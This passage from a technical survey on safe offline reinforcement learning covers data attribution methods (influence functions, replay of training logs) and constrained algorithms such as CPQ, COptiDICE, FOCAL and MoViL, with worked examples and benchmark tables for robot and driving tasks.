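| HalfCheetah | 315 → 400 | 0.71 → 0.89 | Lower | Lower |
| Ant | 279 → 400 | 0.70 → 0.91 | Higher | Lower |

PointGoal and CarGoal can occupy at most 40 cells because their remaining reward is always 0 or 1. Entropy rose in all five tasks, but cost fell for both methods in only two. Reward rose in every case except A-Lag on Ant.

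The grid shows how well the dataset covers the policy's instructions, but not how well it covers the states near hazards. A dataset could contain every combination of requested reward and remaining budget and still have no example of steering out of a hazard.

### Influence functions

After a policy fails, an engineer can ask which recorded runs contributed. Suppose a cloned policy drives the Point robot into a hazard. Retraining without each of the 2,022 runs in turn would show how much each one mattered, but would require 2,022 extra trainings. An **influence function** estimates the effect of removing each run from a single trained policy's data, without retraining.

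1. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$. At the minimum, the slope is zero: $\nabla L(\hat\theta)=0$.
2. Give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfies $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example.
3. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around $\hat\theta$. For a small change, $\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)\approx H(\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, so the parameters move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$.
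4. Choose a quantity $\mathcal{Q}(\theta)$ that measures the failure. Its change per unit of extra weight is the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,\mathcal{Q})=-\nabla\mathcal{Q}(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would make the failure worse. Deleting one of $M$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/M$. The score for a whole run uses the combined loss of its steps.

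For example, suppose a simple policy always steers by the same amount $\theta$, and the five recorded steering values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 points towards a hazard. Training with squared error gives $\theta=0.2$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is $\theta$ itself, the dangerous example has a score of 0.8 and each of the others has −0.2. The scores predict that deleting the dangerous example would change $\theta$ to 0.2 − 0.8/5 = 0.04, whereas retraining without it gives 0. The score identifies the right example but slightly underestimates its effect, because removing a fifth of the data isn't a small change.

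### From prediction error to safety violations

Influence functions usually measure failure by prediction error, the difference between the policy's action and the correct one. Prediction error is a poor measure of safety because a small steering error beside a hazard can be more dangerous than a large one on open floor.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, therefore replace prediction error with a smoothed measure of constraint violation. Each safety rule $k$ is a function $g_k$ that is positive when a state breaks the rule. To keep the robot 0.3 metres from the centre of a hazard, $g$ could be 0.3 minus the distance in metres. For a test run with states $x_t$, the safety loss is

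$$L_{\text{safety}}=\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\phi_\beta\big(g_k(x_t)\big),\qquad \phi_\beta(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta s}\big).$$

An ordinary cost of 0 or 1 would make every influence score zero because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The slope of $\phi_\beta$ changes gradually. With $\beta=20$, it is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.88 at 10 cm inside the forbidden zone, 0.12 at 10 cm outside and practically zero at half a metre outside. The score therefore depends mainly on violations and near misses. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the score more on the boundary but makes it noisier.

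The method calculates the slope with respect to the policy's parameters by tracing how the parameters affect the action, how the action affects the next state, and how the state affects the safety rule. Li and colleagues recommend this score even when no reliable model of the system exists. But their formula includes the effect of an action on the next state, so it still needs some model of a single step.

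IF-CPS combines this safety score with two others that use prediction error. One gives more weight to early steps because their errors can build up. The other also gives more weight to steps where the system amplifies small disturbances, which requires a model of the motion. IF-CPS rescales each of the three scores to the range from 0 to 1 and takes their unweighted average as the final score.

### How well IF-CPS finds faulty demonstrations

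Li and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. In each, they trained a small neural network by behaviour cloning on 100 demonstrations, 5% to 20% of which they had made faulty. They repeated every test with three random seeds.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results with 10% faulty demonstrations.

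| Environment | Standard influence | Safety score alone | Full IF-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Quadrotor | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Heating and ventilation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The safety score alone beat standard influence in all six environments, so replacing prediction error with constraint violation seems to help. But in four of them, both scores based on weighted prediction error did even better, so much of the improvement comes from accounting for how errors develop over a run.

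Li and colleagues count 18 wins, 2 ties and 4 losses for IF-CPS against standard influence across 24 combinations of environment and fault rate, but their published averages give 20 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss. Both counts favour IF-CPS, but standard influence was a weak baseline, with an AUROC below 0.5 in 11 of the 24 cases. On Quadrotor with 5% faulty demonstrations, its AUROC was 0.00, which means it ranked every faulty demonstration below every good one and the reverse ranking would have separated them perfectly.

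With only three seeds, the averages can also be misleading. IF-CPS had an AUROC of 0.67 on Quadrotor with a standard deviation of 0.47. Two perfect rankings and one completely reversed ranking would produce the same figures, and an engineer who runs the method once would not know which kind they had. Results were also less consistent with 15% or 20% faulty demonstrations. Li and colleagues suspect that so many faults distort the curvature estimate, but they haven't tested this.

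A separate test compared the size of the scores with closeness to a safety boundary. The rank correlation for IF-CPS ranged from 0.18 for heating and ventilation to 0.55 for Pendulum, and was higher than for standard influence in every environment. This is only modest support for IF-CPS, because the safety score is designed to give extra weight to steps near the boundary.

### Retraining without some of the data

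Retraining a controller without one demonstration directly measures the effect of removing it. Doing this for each of 100 demonstrations takes 100 extra trainings, and it can also miss the cause of a failure. If 20 demonstrations cut across the same hazard, removing one leaves 19 that train the controller to do the same, so each of the 20 appears harmless.

Removing groups of similar trajectories avoids this problem and takes less computation. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) describes earlier work by Deshmukh and colleagues, who divided trajectories into clusters and retrained an offline policy leaving out one cluster at a time. With ten clusters, this requires only ten extra rounds of training. But the result depends on how the researcher forms the clusters, and a cluster that mixes harmful and useful trajectories may seem to have little effect. Training also involves chance, so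 each comparison needs several random seeds.

**Shapley values** average the effect of adding a run over subsets of every size, so runs with similar content share the credit or blame. With 50 runs there are about $10^{15}$ subsets, so researchers have to sample. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 2,500 orderings of 50 trajectories for a simple linear control problem, and replaced 80% of the trainings with a single update step to save time.

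The researchers found that a trajectory's value depends on the learning algorithm. With a basic policy-gradient method, trajectories with more varied motion tended to be less valuable, with a correlation of −0.38. When the researchers rescaled the states to stabilise training, the correlation became +0.29. A trajectory's value for one algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to its value for another.

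The Shapley values of individual trajectories also don't reliably predict the effect of removing several together. Removing the ten trajectories with the lowest values made the controller perform much worse than removing ten at random did. The study measured control cost, which combines deviation and effort, and did not measure safety violations.

### Replaying a training log exactly

Attribution is harder for online learners because each experience affects how the policy acts afterwards and therefore what data it collects. Irfan and colleagues mention two methods that estimate attribution from the data the learner actually collected. Hu and colleagues use gradient similarity to link an action to records in the learner's buffer, its store of experience. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate the influence of individual experiences and remove harmful ones.

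D'BEAST instead calculates the effect exactly, for a fixed log. It works with a simple learner that stores one value for each state-action pair in a table. The log records every update to this table in order, with its size. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained policy. A researcher can then change some updates and replay the rest.

Irfan and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They labelled an update as a "bad experience" if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. They compared the full log with a version that omits these updates and a version that keeps them but removes their penalties. The table shows in how many of 40 test runs the car reached the goal.

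| Training stage | Full log | Bad experiences omitted | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the car never reached the goal when the bad experiences, or only their penalties, were removed from the training data, and most failures involved leaving the road. On two stages, removing only the penalties was far worse than removing the whole experiences, probably because training still added the ordinary reward for the dangerous action to the table, which raised that action's estimated value.

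The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the last part of the full task. Irfan and colleagues didn't try removing the same number of ordinary updates for comparison, so some of the effect may come from the amount of data changed. They also trained each stage only once.

The method can also explain single decisions. In one case, the agent chose to steer left and brake instead of driving straight and accelerating. In training episode 435, driving straight from the same state had taken the car off the road. The trained agent preferred steering left by 6.14 points. Removing only the penalty for that event reduced the preference to 0.48 points, and removing the whole experience made the agent prefer driving straight by 1.49 points.

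Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered policies failed. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the trained agent choose the failing policy's action. A single experience was enough in 25 cases. Removing the same number of randomly chosen, unrelated bad experiences never changed the decision.

However, the agent's two best actions often had nearly equal values, so a tiny change could switch its choice. For 26 of the decisions, the log also contained ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same state. Removing these changed the choice in 6 cases, so bad experiences weren't always the whole explanation.

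A changed decision also doesn't show that the car would have avoided the accident. In nine valid test runs, the researchers let a failing policy drive up to the explained decision and then handed control to the trained agent. The agent reached the goal in three runs. In the other six, the handover came too late for even the fully trained agent to recover. Without the explaining experiences, the agent failed in all nine.

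### Costs and sources of error

| Method | Work for 100 demonstrations | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One training, plus an approximate curvature calculation for each demonstration | It predicts small changes around one trained policy |
| Retraining without one run | 100 extra trainings for each seed | Similar runs can cover for one another |
| Retraining without each of 10 groups | 10 extra trainings for each seed | The result depends on the grouping |
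| Exact replay | One logged training, plus a replay for each group of updates tested | It ignores how the change would have affected later data collection |

Exact replay takes little compute for a small table, but it doesn't extend directly to deep neural networks, where one update can change the policy's behaviour in many states. Irfan and colleagues say that these networks would need approximate influence estimates with their own accuracy checks.

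Influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks. Their derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, but engineers often stop training early, and a network's loss can be almost flat in many directions. Li and colleagues add 0.01 to the curvature so that they can invert it. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.001, that direction contributes one eleventh of what it should to the score.

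Calculating the inverse exactly would take too much computation for a large network, so IF-CPS approximates it by repeating a simple calculation five times. Each repetition multiplies the published error bound by $1-\lambda/\tilde\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the added constant and $\tilde\lambda$ is the largest curvature. If $\tilde\lambda=1$, five repetitions reduce the bound by only about 5%, and reducing it by 95% would take about 300. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, and Li and colleagues argue that the error affects rankings less than scores.

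The formula also doesn't transfer directly to algorithms that learn value functions, because these keep changing their own training targets, whereas behaviour cloning minimises a fixed loss. Deleting a run would therefore change later targets as well as the loss on that run. A practical check for any deep policy is to retrain a few times without the highest-scoring runs and see whether the failure disappears.

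All these methods can also trace a failure only to data in the dataset. If the Point robot enters a passage that no run contains, an influence function will still rank some runs highest, but deleting them won't supply the missing data. An engineer can check for missing data by measuring how far the states before the failure are from the nearest recorded states. If the distance is much larger than usual, the policy probably needs new data from that passage.

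## How offline learning algorithms guard against weak data

Engineers often have to train on datasets with known gaps, so the algorithm needs a rule for situations that the data barely covers. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) name three competing aims in such training: keeping to the safety limit, earning reward and staying close to the recorded behaviour. The main families of methods balance these aims differently, and each depends on a different property of the data.

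### Putting a price on cost

The adjustable penalty on cost from earlier sections is called a **Lagrange multiplier**, written $\lambda$, and it works like a price. The algorithm takes recorded steps with rewards and costs, plus a budget $\kappa$, and tries to solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\big).$$

The algorithm finds a policy for the current price, compares its estimated cost $\hat J_c(\pi)$ with the budget and adjusts the price, using a step size $\eta$:

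$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c(\pi)-\kappa)\big\}.$$

The Point robot's shortcuts have a reward of 30 and a cost of 60, while its careful runs have a reward of 20 and no cost. The careful runs are better if the penalty per unit of cost is above 10/60, or about 0.17. Suppose the cost limit is 20, the penalty starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.002. With an accurate cost estimate, one update adds 0.002 × (60 − 20) = 0.08 to the penalty, raising it to 0.18, which is enough to make the policy careful.

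If the algorithm instead estimates the shortcut's cost as 15, each update lowers the penalty weight by 0.01. After ten updates the weight is zero, and the policy takes the shortcut on every run, at three times the permitted cost. With an estimate of 30, the violation is smaller. The updates then lead to a mixture that takes the shortcut on two of every three runs, which has an estimated cost of 20, equal to the limit, and a true cost of 40.

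*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains why errors in cost estimates matter more here than errors in reward estimates. A policy can still improve with wrong reward estimates, provided they rank the actions correctly. But the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so its absolute value matters. If every cost estimate is 5 too low, the ranking doesn't change, but a policy with a true cost of 24 is estimated at 19 and meets a limit of 20.

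The approach needs stable training as well as data that cover the policies it tries along the way. It has to learn the value functions, the policy and the penalty weight together, which Lee and colleagues warn can be very unstable.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested one such method, BEAR-Lag, on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost budget of 5. Its normalised cost ranged from 7.39 to 30.17 on seven tasks. On the eighth, AntRun, its cost was zero but its reward was only 0.02.

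### Choosing the price from a short list

Chemingui and colleagues replace the continuously adjusted penalty weight with a few fixed weights, by default five between 0 and 5. Their method, O3SRL, repeats three steps.

1. **Rewrite the rewards.** For the current price, each recorded reward becomes $r'=r-\lambda\,(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 5 and a price of 2, a safe step gains 0.1 and a step with a cost of 1 loses 1.9.
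2. **Train briefly.** An ordinary offline learning algorithm, which needs no notion of safety, updates the policy ten times on the rewritten data.
3. **Draw the next price.** A method called EXP3, designed for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options, shifts probability towards prices that give the policy a low penalised value. If the policy exceeds the budget, these are the high prices.

O3SRL avoids estimating the policy's cost separately in every round. But EXP3 still needs a value for the current policy, and the proof assumes that this value is correct on average. If the value functions underestimate cost, the method can favour penalty weights on cost that are too low.

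With $n$ recorded samples, $K$ prices and $T$ rounds, the theoretical error is of order

$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}}(n)+\sqrt{K/T}+1/K.$$

More rounds and a finer list of penalty weights shrink the last two terms. Only better data or a better offline algorithm can shrink the first term, which depends on how well the recordings cover good behaviour. The proof applies to the average of all policies from training, but the practical version returns only the last one to save memory.

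Chemingui and colleagues trained O3SRL at three budgets on four tasks. Each cell gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost.

| Task | Budget 5 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.06 | 0.53, 0.71 |
| DroneRun | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.44 |
| BallCircle | 0.62, 0.06 | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.64 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.36 | 0.65, 0.85 |

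The average cost stayed within the limit every time. On BallRun, the policy doubled its reward at the loosest budget by incurring an average cost of about 28. On DroneRun, raising the budget from 20 to 40 increased the actual cost from about 8 to about 18 without increasing the reward.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Penalising cost does not guard against actions that are missing from the data, so many methods also limit how far the policy may depart from the recorded behaviour. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this limit can conflict with the penalty on cost. If half the recorded actions beside a hazard lead into it, a policy that matches the recordings will often enter it too. Training only on safe data removes the conflict but discards the useful steps in unsafe runs.

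The CPQ method checks whether an action resembles anything in the data, not how often it occurs. This makes it suitable for recordings from a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. It first trains a generative model on the recorded actions to detect unfamiliar ones. It then changes the cost estimates, reward estimates and policy.

For the cost value function, CPQ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_c-\mathcal T^{\pi}Q_c\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\ a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

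The first term is the usual error, where $\mathcal T^{\pi}Q_c$ is the recorded cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second term raises the estimated cost of actions from $\nu$, which are those the policy proposes and the detector flags as unfamiliar. The weight $\alpha$ stops growing once the average estimated cost of these actions exceeds 1.5 times the limit $l$.

The reward value function then ignores future reward from any action that fails the cost test. Its training target is

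$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the same product of test and reward estimate.

Suppose the Point robot reaches the unrecorded passage between two hazards, and the network estimates the cost of driving in at 2, against a limit of 20. CPQ pushes this estimate up towards 30. If the step before the passage earns a reward of 1 and driving in has an estimated reward value of 15, the target for that step drops from 1 + 0.95 × 15 = 15.25 to 1, so training no longer favours the route through the passage.

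CPQ relies on the data containing enough safe and rewarding actions, and on the detector classifying them as familiar. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method distorts the cost estimates, because raising them for unfamiliar actions also raises them for similar recorded actions. An ordinary penalty-weighted update with these estimates worked poorly in their early experiments, so they use the yes-or-no test instead.

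If every action in a state fails the test, each has a value of zero, which gives the policy no basis for choosing braking over accelerating. Also, zero is pessimistic only if rewards can't be negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. In a task that subtracts points for delay, a rejected action with a value of 0 would rank above an acceptable one with a value of −3.

### Reweighting the recorded behaviour

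COptiDICE, the method by Lee and colleagues, describes a new policy as a reweighting of the recorded data, as PDOCRL does. Each state-action pair gets the weight $w(s,a)=\mu^{\pi}(s,a)/\mu_D(s,a)$, so a weight of 3 means the new policy visits the pair three times as often as it appears in the data. COptiDICE doesn't estimate values for unrecorded actions.

The algorithm maximises reward minus $\alpha$ times a measure of the difference from the data, while keeping cost within the limit and requiring that the weights describe movement that is physically possible. For a given price $\lambda$, the best weight has a closed form:

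$$w(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ (f')^{-1}\big(e(s,a)/\alpha\big)\Big\},\qquad e=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

Here $\nu$ acts as a state value function, $e$ measures how much better a step turns out than that value, and $f$ defines the difference measure. With $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, for example, the weight is $\max\{0,\,1+e/\alpha\}$. At $\alpha=1$, a step with $e=2$ gets a weight of 3. If the same step has a cost of 1 and the penalty per unit of cost is 4, $e$ falls to −2 and the weight to 0. At $\alpha=10$, the two weights are 1.2 and 0.8, so the new policy stays much closer to the data.

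The average of $w\times c$ over the data estimates the new policy's cost. Lee and colleagues found that limiting this estimate directly could lead to violations, because a finite dataset always leaves some error. They therefore limit an upper bound, which comes from the most unfavourable reweighting $\tilde p$ of the samples within a fixed distance $\rho$ of the data:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[w\,c]\quad\text{while keeping}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\mu_D)\le\rho .$$

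The function $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions. The full version also keeps the reweighted samples consistent with possible movement. If we ignore that requirement and start with equal weights, suppose 2% of steps have a cost of 1, or 20 steps in a run of 1,000. With $\rho=0.01$, the upper bound is about 4.3%, or 43 steps. To keep the bound within a budget of 20, a policy would need an estimated cost of about 6.

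This margin protects against costs that are underrepresented in the data, but not costs that are missing from it. If every recorded cost is zero, the bound is zero for any $\rho$. Lee and colleagues also assume that every state-action pair appears in the data, which is rarely true of real recordings.

Once the algorithm has the weights, it must turn them into a policy, which *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as a separate step in its derivation. Algorithms usually do this by weighted imitation, which can pick a poor policy even from data with good coverage, as Ko and colleagues showed with a counterexample.

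*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that COptiDICE had zero cost on the HalfCheetah speed-limit task and on CarRun. But its normalised cost averaged 7.64 on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and 10.26 in the driving simulator, both with a cost budget of 5.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Sometimes engineers already have a working controller and want to improve it without making it worse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, developed a method for this case. It takes the old controller, or baseline $\pi_b$, and the data that the baseline recorded. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times an action occurs in a state. For rare actions, the new policy copies the baseline's probability:

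$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\quad\text{if } N(s,a)<N_{\min}.$$

It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions with enough data.

Suppose the baseline goes straight on 50% of the time at a certain spot, left 30% and right 20%. The data contain 100 visits to that spot, with 50, 30 and 20 examples of these actions, and the minimum count is 25. If left looks better than straight on, the new policy goes left 80% of the time. It still goes right 20% of the time, even if that leads into a hazard, because right has too few examples for the policy to change how often it is chosen.

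Here, "safe" means only that, with high probability, the new policy performs about as well as the baseline or better. This guarantee does not keep cost within a budget, so if the baseline spends 60 steps per run in hazards, the new policy may do the same. Subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward helps only partly, because the guarantee then covers the combined score, and extra reward can offset extra cost.

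A second version by Laroche and colleagues lets the new policy take a rare action less often than the baseline, but not more often. The new policy could therefore drop the right turn altogether. This version performed better in their experiments.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the sharp cutoff with a limit on how much the policy can change, which tightens as uncertainty grows. An action with 24 examples then gets almost the same treatment as one with 26. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) handle data recorded from people, whose policy nobody can write down, by estimating the baseline from the data. They prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline and report little loss of performance.

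All these versions need reliable knowledge of the baseline and enough repeated visits to the same states. The Point robot's states almost never repeat exactly, so counting exact visits would leave the baseline unchanged in nearly every state. Larger problems need an approximate count, and Laroche and colleagues trained a neural-network version on a navigation task.

### Finding the states from which safety is still possible

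Feasibility methods replace the budget with a yes-or-no question: can the robot still avoid every future violation from here? Let $h(s)$ be negative in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one. The hazard value of a state is

$$V_h(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

the worst violation ahead under the safest possible policy. The state is **feasible** if this value is zero or less. In feasible states the policy should seek reward, and in all others it should reduce the violation ahead.

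FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, sets $h$ to −1 for a step without cost and 25 for a step with cost. The large positive number counteracts discounting. With an exact estimate at $\gamma=0.95$, an unavoidable violation gives a positive value up to 63 steps ahead, compared with 13 steps for the values of −1 and 1 in the PROCO example. In a system with random motion, however, an action looks infeasible even if a violation follows it only about 4% of the time.

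FOCAL first learns these hazard values and the reward values. To avoid underestimating the hazard, it considers only recorded actions when it looks for the safest choice in a state. Then it trains the policy to produce an action $\hat a$ near the recorded action $a$, with a different loss on each side of the boundary:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{feasible:}\quad &\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a),\\ \text{infeasible:}\quad &\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a).\end{aligned}$$

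Here $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ are step sizes rather than trade-off weights, because no recorded step has to trade reward against hazard. FOCAL also skips recorded actions that look unsafe in states that look feasible, so it doesn't imitate actions by which a driver turns a safe situation into a dangerous one.

The distance term limits how far a wrong reward estimate can move the policy from the recorded actions. If the reward estimate never changes by more than 2 per unit of action and $\lambda_r=0.1$, the training target is at most 0.1 away from the recorded action. Many earlier methods instead imitate each recorded action with a weight of $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the average and $\tau$ is a constant. At $\tau=1/3$, overestimating the advantage by 1 multiplies the weight by about 20, so a few errors can dominate training. A version of FOCAL with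 these weights exceeded its cost limit at several points during training on both tasks tested.

Feasibility methods need recordings of both violations and successful escapes from nearby states. Every state looks feasible if the data contain no violations, as FISOR's results on violation-free data showed. If the data contain no escapes, the method may reject a state from which braking would have worked.

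### Shrinking the safe set one step at a time

Wang and Zhang estimate the same kind of region without a discounted value. Their method, MoViL, starts with the set $\mathcal K_0$ of all states without a violation and repeatedly removes states:

$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\{\,s\in\mathcal K_k:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal K_k \text{ with certainty}\,\}.$$

The set $\mathcal K_k$ contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for $k$ more steps. If the robot is driving at a wall too fast to stop, the first round removes the state one step before the crash, the second removes the state before that, and so on until the process reaches a state where braking still works. The labels are always 0 or 1, so a distant danger counts as much as a near one, whereas discounting would give it less weight.

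MoViL learns from recorded data, so it can't try every action. It estimates how often the recorded behaviour in a state avoids a violation and lands in the previous set, and it removes the state if this share is below 10%. If drivers brake in time in only 5% of cases, the method may discard a state that was still safe. Later rounds can't restore it, and earlier states that depended on it may be removed too. To limit such mistakes, MoViL keeps any recorded state followed by at least $k$ safe steps. This rule is sound if motion is deterministic, but in a noisy system it also keeps states from which a driver stayed safe only by luck.

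Wang and Zhang checked the result on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. This problem is small enough for a numerical method to compute the true safe set. They trained on 200,000 steps with random steering.

| Error | MoViL | FISOR |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe | 0.62% | 5.52% |

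MoViL was more accurate overall, but it made a few dangerous mistakes that FISOR avoided. In many of the recordings, the vehicle started near the obstacle and steered at random, which covers the boundary much better than a log of ordinary driving would.

When acting, MoViL checks the actions of a separately trained behaviour clone against its estimates, much like the run-time filters described later. The clone copies only the highest-reward fifth of the runs with a total cost of at most 10. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the clone without this check had the highest reward of the versions tested and an average cost close to the limit. Selecting the runs therefore accounts for part of MoViL's success, and the check lowers the cost further.

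Wang and Zhang also report similar performance when they trained the safety estimates on a quarter of the data. They still trained the clone and the cost estimates on the full dataset, so the test doesn't show that a quarter of the recordings would be enough.

### Recent results by task and budget

The table compares published results for three recent methods on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Each cell gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost, averaged over three training runs with 20 test runs each.

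| Task | O3SRL, budget 5 | FOCAL, budget 5 | MoViL, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.28, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.33, 0.14 | 0.34, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.06 |
| BallCircle | 0.62, 0.06 | 0.55, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| CarCircle | 0.66, 0.11 | 0.71, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.54, 0.00 | 0.47, 0.05 |
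| AntCircle | 0.48, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.06 |

All 24 averages are within the limit, a clear improvement on the older methods. No method has the highest reward throughout.

In the driving simulator, MoViL averaged a reward of 0.58 and a cost of 0.03 at a budget of 10. At a budget of 5, FOCAL averaged a reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.70, while FISOR earned about the same reward, 0.36, at a cost of only 0.25. FOCAL therefore outperformed FISOR only on the robot tasks, where it earned more reward in both simulators. FOCAL met the cost limit on all 26 of the 38 DSRL tasks on which it was tested.

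Comparisons with older methods are less reliable, because published scores for the same algorithm differ widely. At a budget of 5, CPQ's normalised cost on CarRun was 10.49 in the FOCAL study and 0.20 in the study by Chemingui and colleagues. CPQ met the limit on two of the eight tasks in the first study and on five in the second. On DroneRun, FISOR met the limit in the first study, with a cost of 0.55, but exceeded it in the second, with a cost of 2.52. Different settings and random seeds may explain part of this variation.

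The CPQ rows for BallRun, BallCircle, CarCircle and DroneCircle are identical in the FOCAL and MoViL studies, although one study gives a budget of 5 and the other 10. With these budgets, normalised costs from the same test runs should differ by a factor of two, so the rows in at least one study probably come from tests with a different budget from the one it reports.

### Why pessimism can fail in both directions

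Most of these methods are pessimistic, meaning that they assume the worst, or close to it, where data are missing. More pessimism does not always make a policy safer, because a penalty on unfamiliar actions also makes familiar ones look better by comparison, and familiar actions can be dangerous.

Suppose the Point robot is heading for a hazard under a cost limit of 20. The recordings include a late turn with a true cost of 30, but the algorithm estimates it at 18. Braking is not in the recordings. Its true cost is 0, and the algorithm initially estimates it at 5. A pessimistic algorithm adds a penalty of 25 to that estimate because braking is unfamiliar. The new estimate of 30 exceeds the limit, so the algorithm rejects braking and accepts the turn, and the robot drives into the hazard. Without the penalty, an algorithm that minimised cost would have chosen braking.

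If the estimate for the turn is 22 instead, the algorithm rejects both actions, and its fallback rule determines what happens next. In a task where standing still carries no penalty, the policy may learn not to move.

In the FOCAL and MoViL studies, as in the DSRL benchmark, CPQ met the cost limit on some tasks and exceeded it on others. It met the limit on all nine driving tasks but earned rewards of only −0.08 to −0.04. On BallRun it earned a reward of 0.85, but its cost was more than 13 times the limit.

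Wang and Zhang found a similar pattern when they varied how much support MoViL requires before it keeps a state. On DroneCircle, raising the requirement from 0.5% to 20% of the recorded behaviour substantially reduced cost but also lowered reward. At 30%, reward fell further and cost rose again, possibly because the stricter rule discarded so many safe states that the policy had to use its fallback too often.

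An average over tasks can hide both policies that earn almost no reward and policies that exceed the cost limit. In the main table of the 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues, CPQ has an average normalised cost of 1.03 on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, close to the limit of 1. The costs on the individual tasks are 0.00, 0.02, 0.33, 1.28 and 3.52. On the two tasks with almost no cost, the reward was also close to zero, while on the task with the highest cost, the policy incurred three and a half times the allowed amount.

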